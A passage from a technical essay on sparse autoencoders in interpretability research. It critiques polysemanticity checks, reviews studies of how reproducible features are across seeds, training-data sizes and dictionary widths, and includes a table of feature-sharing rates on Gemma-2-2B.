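But I don't think a poor result on Mencattini and colleagues' checks is enough to reject a measure. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE within each limit, which ordinary training is not designed to find, so even the true polysemanticity could give a high V on a set of trained SAEs. The theorem also compares SAEs from one fixed class. Among TopK SAEs of the same width, a lower L0 usually means a higher error, so many of the pairs probably compare a wide SAE with a narrower one. The wide SAE can fit better and also hedge less, in which case it would be correct to rate it as less polysemantic.

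Mencattini and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so passing them would not validate a measure. The results are more useful as a warning that explanation scores tend to improve as codes become sparser and fit improves, whether or not the concepts are better separated.

### Do the same features reappear?

Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

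Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this in more detail by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if any atom in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own atom. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average combines a large group that reappeared almost every time with a smaller group that almost never did.

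The features that almost never reappeared also seemed to matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing four times as many of them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the network's predictions than removing stable features. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

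This is a partial defence of SAEs, since most of what a dictionary contributes is reproducible. It is less reassuring for someone interested in a rare feature. Such a feature could represent something real and still be unstable, because squared error gives it little weight.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features reflect several valid descriptions of the same thing. Individual atoms change from run to run, but together they cover similar subspaces. This would make sense for concepts that fill several dimensions, where rotated sets of atoms can work equally well. However, the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Better evidence is that a subspace fitted to the unstable atoms of one run describes those of another run almost as well as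 the atoms it was fitted to.

They then pooled the features from several runs and built new SAEs from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and had competitive SAEBench scores. Archetypal SAEs, which tie the atoms to the data, are another attempt to improve stability. Either approach can make results more repeatable, but a repeatable feature may still mix concepts. When concepts form a hierarchy, for example, every run could learn the same absorbed features because they give the lowest loss.

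The amount of training data affects the features an SAE learns much more than it affects the fit. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They matched the encoder directions and the atoms separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

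| Gemma-2-2B, share of features also found with 500 million tokens | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU with L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Training on 25 or 50 million tokens gave reconstructions about as good as training on 500 million. Explanation scores did not consistently improve with more data and depended more on which activations the SAE was trained on. Choosing unusually diverse activations raised the scores in 79% of comparisons but made the reconstructions worse.

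The share of matching features may even be too high. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less. Comparing two runs on 500 million tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from the smaller samples.

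In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the L1 SAEs were more reproducible than the BatchTopK SAEs at every sample size. L1 runs also agreed better than TopK runs in Fel and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2. Reproducibility could be an advantage of L1 that measures of fit do not show. However, some of Ghosh and colleagues' L1 SAEs had around 1,000 active latents, while their BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160, so the difference in L0 may explain some of the gap.

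Features also change with dictionary size, as Leask and colleagues found in work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues. Leask and colleagues argued that SAE latents are not canonical units of analysis. For example, Bussmann and colleagues' latent for female words no longer covered "Lily" in a larger SAE. A better optimiser or more data would not remove this dependence, because SAEs of different sizes have different optimal dictionaries.
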